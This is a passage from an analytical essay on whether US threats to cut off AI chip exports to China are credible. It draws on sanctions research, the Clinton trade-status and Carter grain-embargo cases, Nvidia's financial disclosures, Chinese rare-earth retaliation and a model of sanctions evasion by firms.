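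That sample is limited for judging credibility because it leaves out every threat that the target refused and the sender then carried out. It mostly compares cases where the target gave in with cases where the sender backed down. Bapat and colleagues counted carried-out threats as failures, which is closer to what a government making a threat would want to know. They still found that a high cost to the target made success more likely, whichever other factors they included.

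Their results were less clear for trade dependence, which they measured as the target's trade with the sender as a share of the target's economy. Greater dependence made imposed sanctions more likely to succeed, but its effect on threats was ambiguous. Walentek and colleagues instead measured dependence as the sender's share of the target's total trade, and found that it made threats more likely to succeed. Both measures can mislead, because governments rarely threaten to stop all trade. Advanced chips might be a small share of what China buys from the United States and its partners and still be very hard for Chinese companies to replace.

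### Whether threats and sanctions reveal resolve

If a threat reveals the sender's resolve, issuing one should make concessions more likely. Whang and colleagues tested this against the simpler explanation that targets give in when they depend heavily on the sender. They found robust support for the dependence explanation and no evidence that threats worked by revealing resolve. According to Walentek and colleagues, the test measured dependence with total trade figures, which are crude for sanctions that cover only a few goods, and treated a public threat as the source of information about resolve.

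Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, found that targets rarely changed their view of the sender's resolve after a sanction was imposed, and changed it much less than they did after a military challenge. Their estimates come from a statistical model based on a signalling game in which the sender imposes a sanction, the target resists or gives in, and the sender then decides whether to escalate. Targets weren't already certain that the sender would escalate, since on average they put the chance at only about 41% beforehand. Whang and Kim's explanation is that sanctions cost the sender so little that a bluffing government can impose them as easily as a determined one. A threat should be even less informative than an imposed sanction, since the sender hasn't yet begun to bear the cost.

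This finding fits Lektzian and Sprecher's argument that democracies tend to choose sanctions that cost them little. It also suggests that expensive sanctions might be more informative, though there are so few of them that this is harder to test. The finding applies only to sanctions already in place, because Whang and Kim left the threat stage out of their model. Once a costly cutoff had started, the target could learn a lot from it about the sender's resolve, even if the expected cost had made the earlier threat hard to believe.

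To measure a sender's resolve, Walentek and colleagues used its democracy score, from 0 to 10, as a stand-in for audience costs. Among threats that ended without sanctions, each extra point multiplied the odds of success by 1.085, but this increase was not statistically significant. The score mattered only when they compared threats with imposed sanctions, where each extra point lowered the odds of success for imposed sanctions by about 14% relative to the odds for threats. Part of that gap comes from imposed sanctions doing slightly worse as senders become more democratic, so it is weak evidence that audience costs make threats work.

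They also measured diplomatic distance by counting the alliances that link two countries, so a direct alliance is one step and an ally's ally is two. They expected close partners to understand each other's intentions better. Distance had no clear effect on threats alone, but threats did worse relative to imposed sanctions with each step. If the pattern holds for countries as distant as the United States and China, Washington would have to rely more on imposing sanctions than on threatening them.

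### Whether backing down weakens later threats

A target can also judge a sender by its past behaviour. In *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, Kleinberg (2008) argues that a government that regularly carries out its sanctions threats gains a reputation for resolve, which makes its next threat more believable and more likely to succeed. Kleinberg tested the argument on TIES data and concluded that potential senders "might do well to mind their reputations".

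Peterson's *Sending a Message* looked at how targets of American sanctions threats responded to what the United States had recently done to other countries that resisted. A target was less likely to give in if Washington had recently backed down against another country. The paper found weaker evidence that a target was more likely to give in if Washington had recently imposed sanctions on a country that resisted. These results suggest that backing down hurts later threats more than imposing sanctions helps them.

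Walentek and colleagues found a similar pattern with a broader measure, the average strength of the sender's commitment in its earlier cases. Each step on a three-point scale doubled the odds that a threat would succeed. But the coders judged how committed the sender appeared, and a sender that appears committed may choose disputes it is likely to win.

Sechser's research on threats between states, mostly military ones, is less encouraging. A University of Virginia article quotes his finding that following through on a threat "seems to carry few reputation benefits" and may carry considerable costs. One possible explanation for the difference is that using force alarms a government's neighbours in a way that stopping some trade does not.

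If Kleinberg and Peterson are right, backing down not only angers a sender's own public but also weakens its future threats. In the threat game, this extra loss would be part of *a*, the sender's loss from backing down, and would make the present threat more credible, but only if the leader cares about it. The cost of a cutoff arrives within months, whereas the damage to a country's reputation may fall on a later government.

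### The threat to China's trade status

The United States threatened to end China's most-favoured-nation trade status, which would have been expensive for both countries, before it had AI chips to withhold on today's scale. Since 1980, this status had given Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, but Washington had to renew it every year. According to Kleinberg, the renewals became controversial after the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Human rights activists, anti-communist conservatives and industries that wanted protection from Chinese competition saw the renewals as leverage.

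In May 1993, President Bill Clinton signed an executive order that made the 1994 renewal of China's most-favored-nation trade status depend on its progress on human rights. By making a public demand with a fixed date, he was clearly trying to make it harder for himself to back down. But Clinton had also made employment his first priority, and the United States-China Business Council, which represents American companies trading with China, estimated that ending the status could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. Companies lobbied hard to keep it, while supporters of human rights in China disagreed about how to promote them.

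China refused to yield. In May 1994, Clinton renewed its trade status anyway and said he would no longer link it to human rights. Congress debated the renewal every year until 2000, when China received the status permanently.

Clinton faced an audience cost for backing down, but it was too small to make him carry out the threat. Critics at home accused him of a humiliating surrender, and he evidently preferred that to losing jobs and trade. Chinese leaders had already seen several years of congressional threats go unfulfilled, and they could follow the companies' campaign in the American press.

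The high sender cost may not be the only reason the threat failed. Concessions on human rights could have weakened the Communist Party's hold on power, so Chinese leaders might have refused even if they had been certain of losing the trade status. The episode does show that a president can publicly commit himself to a deadline and still decide that carrying out the threat would hurt his own country too much. Beijing experienced this first-hand, which would matter if targets learn from a sender's record as Kleinberg and Peterson suggest.

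### The grain embargo on the Soviet Union

In January 1980, less than two weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter stopped the sale of 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviet Union. He still allowed the sale of 8 million tonnes that the United States had promised under a 1975 agreement. The embargo is useful mainly as evidence of what happens to a sender's resolve once the costs begin. It provides little evidence about how targets respond to threats, because it came so soon after the invasion.

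Carter expected farmers and grain companies to object, so the government took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support prices. In Quek's terms, it was trying to pay part of the sender cost itself. But the Soviet Union bought more grain from other countries, especially Argentina, and many American farmers concluded that they were losing a market for nothing. Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to lift the embargo and did so in April 1981, though Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

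Reagan was more hostile to the Soviet Union than Carter had been, so his decision to lift Carter's grain embargo is hard to explain by a general lack of resolve towards Moscow. The embargo hurt a well-organised group at home and did limited damage abroad because other sellers filled the gap. A target that expects both effects has reason to wait out an embargo, even if it believes the sender will carry out its threat at first. Compensation may keep an industry quiet for a while, but it doesn't replace the customers the industry fears losing for good.

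### How far the evidence carries over to chips

The TIES data end in 2005, when China's economy was much smaller and less able to withstand American pressure. China was the target in only about 45 of the 1,412 cases (3.2%). There were also fewer independent disputes than cases, because the researchers opened a separate case for each target. For instance, 71 of the 186 non-trade cases between 2000 and 2005 were American threats against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court. The United States made all of these threats to get agreements exempting Americans from prosecution. The way small countries responded to them may reveal very little about how China would respond.

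The democracy score hardly helps anyone judge a particular American threat. The United States scored 10 out of 10 in 2000, and its score would have been the same whether its president was about to keep a promise or break one. Chinese officials need to know how much a specific president would suffer for backing down over chips, which a country's score doesn't measure.

Bapat and colleagues found that threats were somewhat more successful when the United States made them and somewhat less successful when they involved restricting exports. Each effect had a consistent direction but was statistically significant in only about half of the models. The export finding may reflect the problem Carter had with grain, since most exports have other suppliers. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced AI chips, and nearly all of them are in the United States or countries that work closely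 with it. A chip cutoff could therefore hurt the target more than a typical export ban, which should make the threat more effective.

However, China can retaliate more strongly than a typical target. When Walentek and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure of economic power, both threats and sanctions were less successful against targets with complex economies and more market power relative to the sender. China has a complex economy and considerable market power, including a dominant position in rare earth magnets. These strengths raise the sender's cost and probably lower China's, since a country with many advanced industries is better able to develop a substitute for the chips.

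When governments impose sanctions, they restrict companies, which then look for other partners, evade the rules or change their business. Most of the cost of a sanction may come from that adjustment and be over fairly soon. Morgan and Kobayashi therefore suspect that the usual theory is wrong to treat the cost as a steady loss that stops when the sender lifts the sanction. If they are right, a Chinese company that has rewritten its software to run on domestic chips has already borne most of the cost of a cutoff. Washington could offer to restore the licences, but the company might not want to rewrite its software again, and the American chipmaker might not get its customer back.

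## What a chip cutoff costs the sender

A real chip cutoff causes several losses, which the earlier example combined into a single sender cost, *c*. They include stock that nobody else wants, profit on lost sales, customers who never return, and the damage from any Chinese retaliation, and they fall on different people at different times. Nvidia's accounts are the best place to start because Nvidia sells most of the chips in question and has already been through one cutoff.

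### The H20 write-down and the blocked sales

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter that ended on 27 April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It forecast total revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter, which would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction. H20 sales to China would therefore have made up roughly 15% of the resulting $53 billion.

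Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. It had first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it reused some of the materials. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, lead times for some products have exceeded twelve months, and the company places some orders that it cannot cancel. A sudden licence requirement can therefore affect many months of production. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for its own China chip, the MI308.

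The $4.5 billion charge and the $10.5 billion of lost revenue overlap, so adding them to get $15 billion would overstate Nvidia's loss. The price of a chip covers both production cost and profit, so the revenue lost on a finished chip already includes the money spent making it. If the written-down stock was exactly what Nvidia would have shipped by the end of July, its loss before tax would be $10.5 billion, made up of $4.5 billion in wasted production costs and $6 billion in lost profit. If Nvidia had not yet paid to make some of the chips it would have shipped, it would have saved that money and lost less.

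### China's share of Nvidia's revenue

China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen sharply since the H20 restriction. The figures in Nvidia's *Segment Information* cover everything the company sells, including gaming chips, and are grouped by where customers have their headquarters.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
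| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

In fiscal 2026, revenue from China fell by about a fifth while revenue from everywhere else rose by 86%. Most of the drop in China's share of revenue therefore came from higher revenue in other countries.

Nvidia adopted this method only in late 2025. It previously sorted revenue by shipping destination, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Sales are now classified only by the direct customer. If a Taiwanese company builds servers for a Chinese buyer, the sale counts as Taiwanese, and if a Singaporean company rents out all its chips to Chinese users, the sale counts as Singaporean. The 9% therefore probably understates how much Nvidia depends on Chinese demand.

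Licensed sales of data-centre chips to China have become a very small part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of its total revenue for the quarter, which the news agency Xinhua reported as $115.8 billion. Nvidia had forecast $108 billion, assuming it would sell no data-centre processors to China, and would have beaten that forecast by more than $5 billion without the licensed sales.

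Analysts had expected much more. UBS thought H200 licences could restore $5 billion to $10 billion of revenue a quarter, AllMind AI reported. But Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. *This China Wildcard Could Supercharge Nvidia* (Jain, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that every 100,000 H200s are worth about $3 billion, which would make the chips in Hong Kong worth around $18 billion.

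The United States would lose very little by ending these licences, which should make a threat to end them credible. But a government that already keeps most of the chips out has little to fear from losing them. Nvidia stopped the shipments itself in November and did not explain why.

### When another buyer takes the chip

A lost sale to China reduces revenue only if nobody else buys the chip. When chips are scarce, a seller with a waiting list can sell the same chip to the next customer. In November 2025, Nvidia reported that "cloud GPUs are sold out", referring to the processors it sells for AI. TrendForce added that chips already installed, including the much older Ampere generation, were running at full capacity.

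The seller's loss depends on whether other customers can use the chip and whether the factory has already made it. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 30 to make. The resale prices below are invented for illustration.

| The chip that China would have bought | The seller's best alternative | Loss per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A chip anyone can use, with other buyers waiting | Sell it elsewhere for 100 | 0 |
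| A chip anyone can use, already made, with no buyers waiting | Sell it elsewhere for 60 | 40 |
| A chip designed for China, already made | Sell it elsewhere for 20 | 80 |
| A chip designed for China, not yet made, with no other use for the factory | Save the 30 it would have cost | 70 |
| A chip designed for China, not yet made, where the factory can make a chip others want | Make and sell the other chip, for the same profit | 0 |

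The H200 is close to the first case. Selling it elsewhere may even be more profitable, because the US government charges a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China. If Nvidia sells an H200 for $30,000 and customs values it at that price, the tariff is $7,500. If Nvidia can't pass any of that on to the Chinese customer, it would make more by selling the chip elsewhere for anything above $22,500.

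The H20 was closer to the third case in April 2025, because Nvidia had designed it mainly for China and already had chips in stock. Customers who could buy faster chips had little reason to want it. One buyer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s in the quarter to July 2025, but that was only 8% of the revenue Nvidia had expected to lose that quarter.

Nvidia sold little of the stock even after the US government granted licences in August 2025, making only about $60 million from them by the following January. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed the missing orders to geopolitical tensions and growing competition, according to TrendForce. A sender that stops sales briefly can't count on getting its customers back, so even a short cutoff may be expensive.

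Over a longer period, though, the factory can switch to other chips, as in the last row of the table. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025) reported that Nvidia narrowly beat revenue forecasts in the quarter to July 2025 without selling any H20s to China. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia again shipped no Hopper data-centre chips there, against $4.6 billion a year earlier, and its revenue rose by 85%. The Energy Mag reported that after the H20 restriction, the top revenue goal used to set Nvidia executives' pay for fiscal 2026 automatically fell from $190 billion to $160 billion. Demand far outran expectations, and actual revenue was $215.9 billion, above even the original goal.

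Nvidia's fast growth would prove that other buyers replaced all the lost Chinese sales only if production was the limit, so that every chip for China meant one fewer for somebody else. Otherwise, Nvidia might have grown even faster by selling to China too. The description "sold out" suggests that production was roughly the limit for the newest chips. This was less true of the H20 in April 2025, when Nvidia already had finished chips in stock.

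Resale also has limits in a boom. Nvidia warns investors that its customers need data centres, energy and capital, and that a shortage of any of these could reduce its revenue. A cloud company in Texas can't use another 50,000 chips until it has the power to run them. A cutoff might also last longer than the chip shortage, and a loss that looked close to zero at the start would then grow.

### Data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers

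Chinese companies also use American chips that never enter China. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that giant data centres in Malaysia have become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. The November 2026 rule aimed to close this route, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Far more money depends on this route than on the licensed sales.

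The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. If the whole loss fell on Nvidia, it would equal 10% to 13% of the company's revenue at the October quarter's rate, and about five or six times its licensed sales to China. Scott (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Faces $200 Billion Revenue Question*, reports a much higher figure from Ram Parmeshwaran of the investment firm Octarian Capital, who estimated that 25% to 30% of Nvidia's sales go to China and affiliated countries, and that these sales could be worth more than $200 billion a year by 2027.

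*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, looks for traces of this trade in public data by comparing Taiwan's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Taiwan. China counts goods by where they were made, so servers that reach it through Malaysia or Indonesia appear only in China's figures. Servers from those two countries had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign that many contained AI chips. They put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Price is indirect evidence of a server's contents, but ordinary servers rarely cost that much.

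| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.4 billion in one quarter | Licensed data-centre chips sold to China |
| Nanos and colleagues | At least $11 billion in 2026 | Suspected AI servers in public trade data, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Jefferies | $44 billion to $62 billion in a year | Revenue that the November 2026 rule could remove |
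| Octarian Capital | More than $200 billion a year by 2027 | Nvidia's sales to China and affiliated countries |

The Octarian figure is best read as an upper limit, because it includes countries whose data centres also serve non-Chinese customers. The rule also exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), so an American cloud company in Malaysia can go on buying chips for its other customers. Octarian had not owned Nvidia shares for a year or more, partly because Parmeshwaran was worried about how much of the company's revenue depended on OpenAI.

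All these estimates measure sales at risk, and resale would reduce the actual loss. Parmeshwaran said that a chip blocked from Malaysia could plausibly find a buyer in Texas, though he thought a hard ban on sales to China would remove this offset. Redirecting that many chips at once would probably push prices down. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips at a price of 1, and a cutoff removes the buyers of 25 of them. If it has to cut its price by 10% for everyone to attract enough new buyers, its revenue falls to 90, a loss of 10 instead of 25. On the 2027 revenue forecast of $750 billion that Parmeshwaran used, a 10% price cut would still cost Nvidia $75 billion a year.

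Some losses had begun by early December. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that the American server makers Dell and Super Micro had told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Asian operators and their lenders bear much of these losses, but the chips the operators resell will compete with Nvidia's new ones.

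Nvidia had started to reduce its exposure before the rule came out. It reportedly told cloud companies abroad that they had to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If so, Nvidia would have lost some of the sales even without the rule.

Nvidia's share price is another measure of the cost, but a poor one, because nobody can tell how much of its fall came from the export rule. On 2 December, Gayed put the shares at 38% below their high for the year, while a fund of semiconductor companies had risen by 30% over twelve months. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November over personal allegations and then returned, and Congress was questioning him about chip smuggling.

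### Losses to suppliers and the US government

A cutoff also hurts companies outside the United States, including TSMC, Taiwanese server assemblers, and the South Korean firms that make most of the high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, after China told companies to stop buying H20s, Jefferies found that Nvidia had suspended all packaging and server production for the chip in Taiwan, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s H20 China AI GPU Is Now Completely Banned In The Country*. An American cutoff would have much the same effect on the factories as that Chinese decision did.

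These foreign losses can raise *c* even though they are not part of it. Part of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was for purchases it had committed to, so an American company bore some of its suppliers' losses. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments may also become less willing to help enforce the controls if their companies keep losing orders, although they have less reason to complain while TSMC can fill the same production lines with other chips.

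The US government could also lose income. In August 2025, it expressed an "expectation" that it would receive 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it had not published a rule requiring this. That share would have been $1.2 billion on sales of $8 billion a quarter, but $9 million on the $60 million that Nvidia actually earned under the licences.

The 25% tariff on H200s could have raised about $600 million on the October quarter's $2.4 billion of sales, if officials valued the chips at their sale price. The tariff is part of the arrangement for China, so the government loses that revenue when Nvidia sells the chips elsewhere. Because other buyers are waiting, a cutoff might cost the Treasury more than it costs Nvidia.

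Taxpayers also bear part of any write-down, because a company that earns less pays less tax. Nvidia's figures imply that the H20 charge lowered its income tax by about $800 million, leaving an after-tax loss of $3.7 billion. These sums are tiny compared with the federal budget, and I doubt they would determine whether a president carried out a threat.

### The argument about long-run market share

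Nvidia's main argument against export controls is that they could cause the United States to lose a market permanently. In August 2025, its CEO, Jensen Huang, described China as the world's second-largest computing market and a $50 billion opportunity. UBS put the Chinese market for AI computing at about the same size that year and estimated that local companies met only 20% of the demand.

The argument depends on software as well as sales. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will improve the software for those chips, making the chips more attractive to later buyers. Nvidia also warns investors that demand for its products could fall if developers run open-source models, which anyone can download, on competitors' platforms. Since Chinese companies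 make many of the best open models, the damage to Nvidia could spread well beyond China.

Some investors expect Chinese chipmakers to gain a great deal from U.S. export controls. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be helping Huawei, Cambricon and others in a way that subsidies never could.

One reply is that Beijing wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does. It held back H200s that the US government was willing to license, and it had reportedly required state-linked computing centres to use at least 50% domestic chips even before it told companies to stop buying H20s. Nvidia can't keep a market that the Chinese government has decided to close. A defender of Nvidia could answer that Beijing made this decision because it had learned from the controls of 2022 to 2025 not to rely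 on American supply. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the record since 2025 isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Critics of Nvidia's argument also point out that US controls restrict Chinese chipmakers' access to advanced manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, so a cutoff could leave them with more orders than they can fill. In that case, Chinese buyers would be short of chips for a while, and the chipmakers would gain market share more slowly than demand alone would allow.

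Nvidia's loss from a cutoff depends heavily on whether Beijing would have pushed it out anyway, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose China spends $50 billion a year on AI chips, Nvidia would have had half of the market, and it keeps 70 cents of each dollar after production costs. A one-year cutoff would then cost Nvidia $17.5 billion if it couldn't sell the chips elsewhere. If the cutoff also permanently lowered its market share by ten percentage points, it would lose another $3.5 billion a year. At a 10% annual discount rate, those future losses equal $35 billion today, twice the immediate loss. But if Beijing's own policies would have taken those ten points two years later, the cutoff would cause only two years of the long-run loss, or about $6 billion.

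A threat alone may push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, so some of the long-run loss can also occur before any cutoff. This shift lowers both *c* and *L*.

### Retaliation

Retaliation may be the largest part of the sender cost, and it is the hardest to estimate because Chinese officials choose its size. They can also direct it at the chip seller. According to Game Industry Library, China's preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia concerns the degraded products it sold in China to comply with US export controls. Nvidia could face fines and business restrictions as a result.

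China can also withhold materials. Its clearest retaliation for a chip rule came on 3 December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory. All three have military or electronic uses, and China is the main producer of each.

China had more leverage with rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in car motors, missiles and disk drives. On 4 April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. These controls don't count as a cost of the chip cutoff, because China was responding to President Trump's new tariffs, five days before the US government restricted the H20. But they showed what China could do. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May.

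Washington dropped its curbs on chip-design software that July in exchange for magnet licences. It also agreed that month to license the H20 again, a decision some officials linked to the same deal.

A second round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. This affiliates rule brought thousands of subsidiaries under the controls. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its licensing system and claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It said it would review exports for advanced chips case by case, which threatened the supply chain for Nvidia's products. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule,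 each for a year. The April controls stayed in force, though China promised to issue licences more freely.

In both rounds, the United States gave up a recent export control to get rare earths flowing again. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington finds a shortage of magnets harder to bear than the loss of some of its controls. But the United States gave up only new measures and kept the main chip controls of 2022 to 2024 throughout. Tariffs were also part of both negotiations, so nobody can say exactly what it conceded because of the magnet shortage.

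Rare earths make a good threat because withholding them costs China little. The US Geological Survey estimated American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals at only about $170 million in 2024, less than Nvidia earned from H20s in a typical week before the restriction. But a $50,000 car may need a magnet worth a few dollars, so China can disrupt a lot of American production by giving up a small amount of sales. China's threat therefore has a low *c* and a high *L*, at least until other countries build their own mines and magnet factories, which takes years.

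Any estimate of the sender's cost, *c*, that counts only chipmakers' lost revenue is probably much too low, because it leaves out retaliation against other industries. Suppose a cutoff costs American chip companies $10 billion after they resell what they can to other buyers, and there is a one-in-three chance that China responds with a rare-earth embargo that costs American manufacturers $60 billion. The expected cost is then $30 billion, two-thirds of it outside the chip industry. The $60 billion is invented, and the true figure would depend on stockpiles and on how long the embargo lasted.

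The truce was fragile by December 2026. The suspensions agreed in 2025 ran only until November 2026, so after that the truce depended on both governments being willing to extend them. Washington tightened its chip controls again that month. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia: Closing a Loophole*, immediately asked whether Beijing would retaliate, and suggested that rare earths might become an issue again. The halt in H200 shipments had also put the future of the licensing arrangement in doubt. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues wrote that the United States had begun to escalate and that China had so far made only an initial response.

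## How chipmakers' losses influence government decisions

Chinese retaliation would hurt carmakers, defence companies and other users of rare earth magnets, but none of them can know in advance how much they would lose. Nvidia can estimate its loss from a cutoff within days, as it did in April 2025. It therefore has a strong reason to oppose a cutoff before the government decides, and to press for exceptions afterwards.

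In the threat game, the government weighs *c* against *a* + *b* as if it were one person. In practice, officials disagree about the size of all three. A chipmaker can try to persuade them that *c* is larger than they thought or *b* smaller. It can also influence how strictly officials enforce a cutoff after the cutoff begins.

### A model of sanctions that companies may evade

Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, examine when a government will enforce sanctions against its own companies. Their model has a sender, a target, and a firm from the sender's country that sells to the target. It uses four quantities:

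- π is the firm's share of the target's market, from 0 to 1. Foreign competitors hold the rest.
- Ω is the difficulty the target has in replacing the firm's goods.
- δ is the political cost to the target's leaders of yielding, on top of what they give up.
- *x* is the effort the sender puts into enforcement.

A simplified version shows where the model's main threshold comes from. Let the disputed issue be worth 1 to the target. Yielding costs it 1 + δ. If it holds out and the firm really stops selling, it loses πΩ. It therefore yields when πΩ is at least 1 + δ, and dividing both sides by Ω gives the smallest market share that makes the sanction work:

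π* = (1 + δ)/Ω

| Difficulty of replacing the goods (Ω) | Political cost of yielding (δ) | Market share needed (π*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 (impossible) |

In the last row, even a monopolist that obeyed the sanction perfectly could not hurt the target enough.

A larger market share can make a sanction not worth enforcing, although the formula alone suggests that a larger share is always better for the sender. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm with market share π earns π from the target's market and pays a fine of 1 if the government catches it evading the sanction, which happens with probability *x*. The firm obeys only if *x* is at least π, so a firm with 30% of the market must face a 30% chance of a fine, and a firm with 90% must face a 90% chance. If enforcement costs the government 0.4*x* and the firm's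 lost business costs the government another 0.8π, making the firm obey costs the government 1.2π. If the concession is worth 1 to the sender, enforcement is worthwhile only when π is below about 0.83.

With Ω at 2 and δ at 0, the sanction works when the firm's share is between 0.5 and 0.83. Raising δ to 0.5 narrows the range to between 0.75 and 0.83. At a δ of 0.7, no share works, because the target yields only if the share is at least 0.85, and the firm's own government won't discipline it if the share is above 0.83.

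Bapat and Kwon's general result is similar. They find that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the firm has a moderate share of the target's market. A small share gives the sender no leverage, while a very large one gives the firm a strong reason to evade the sanctions and the government a strong reason to enforce them weakly. They also conclude that governments are likely to impose sanctions only when conditions don't favour success. This fits Morgan and Kobayashi's argument that the targets most open to pressure tend to give in before the sender imposes sanctions.

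Bapat and Kwon tested the model's implications on the TIES dataset. If sanctions' success rises and then falls with market share, this could help explain why other researchers using the same data got mixed results for trade dependence. Suppose sanctions worked 10% of the time at a market share of 0.2, 50% at 0.6 and 10% at 1. A statistical model that allowed only for a steady rise or fall would show no effect. But TIES is weak evidence about chips on this point too, because it contains few cases that were expensive for the sender.

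In the model, a target can also doubt enforcement. Chinese officials might be certain that Washington would announce a cutoff but expect it to enforce the cutoff badly. If Chinese companies could get 60% of the blocked chips through intermediaries at no extra cost, they would lose 40 from a cutoff that would have cost them 100 if fully enforced.

### How well the model fits Nvidia

Nvidia's chips were hard to replace in 2025, when UBS estimated that Chinese companies could meet only a fifth of local demand. American chipmakers might have supplied up to 80% of the market if both governments had let them. With Ω at 2, an 80% share is enough for a cutoff to work at either of the first two thresholds in the table.

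US chipmakers' share of chips sold into China is now much lower. At the rate of the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales would total $9.6 billion a year, about a fifth of the $50 billion UBS estimated for the Chinese market in 2025. For a cutoff to work at that share, Ω would have to be at least 5 when δ is 0, and at least 7.5 when δ is 0.5.

The answer changes if the market includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule could remove $44 billion to $62 billion a year. If all of that was Nvidia's revenue and came from Chinese demand that UBS had left out, Nvidia's share of the market would be roughly 60%. This calculation is very rough and adds estimates from different years, but it suggests that most of Washington's remaining leverage was in overseas rentals, which it had largely left unrestricted until November 2026.

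π is fixed in the model, but Beijing has been lowering it by restricting imports of H200s that the US government was willing to license. A target that expects threats can lower π below π* in advance if it is willing to use worse chips in the meantime.

The model also treats evasion as the firm's own decision. The Associated Press reported that Huang told Congress in December 2026 that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had not knowingly diverted chips to China (*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). But a chipmaker that sells through server makers and cloud companies may lose business if it checks too closely where the chips end up.

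US officials suspected the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that he had ordered a stop to sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), he also indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers who distribute its products in South-East Asia that it had blocked sales to a wider network linked to a former Megaspeed executive. The committee's Republican leaders, who are critics of Nvidia, chose which parts of the interview to summarise. If the summary is accurate, though, Nvidia could stop its own sales to the blocked buyers while they still got its chips through other companies.

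### Lobbyists and the president

Teter also helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, the effort aimed to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS.

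The $10.5 million spent on lobbying is tiny compared with the sales at stake. In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia's licensed China sales brought in that much about every ten hours. Lobbying budgets are therefore a poor measure of how much a chipmaker cares about a decision or how much influence it has.

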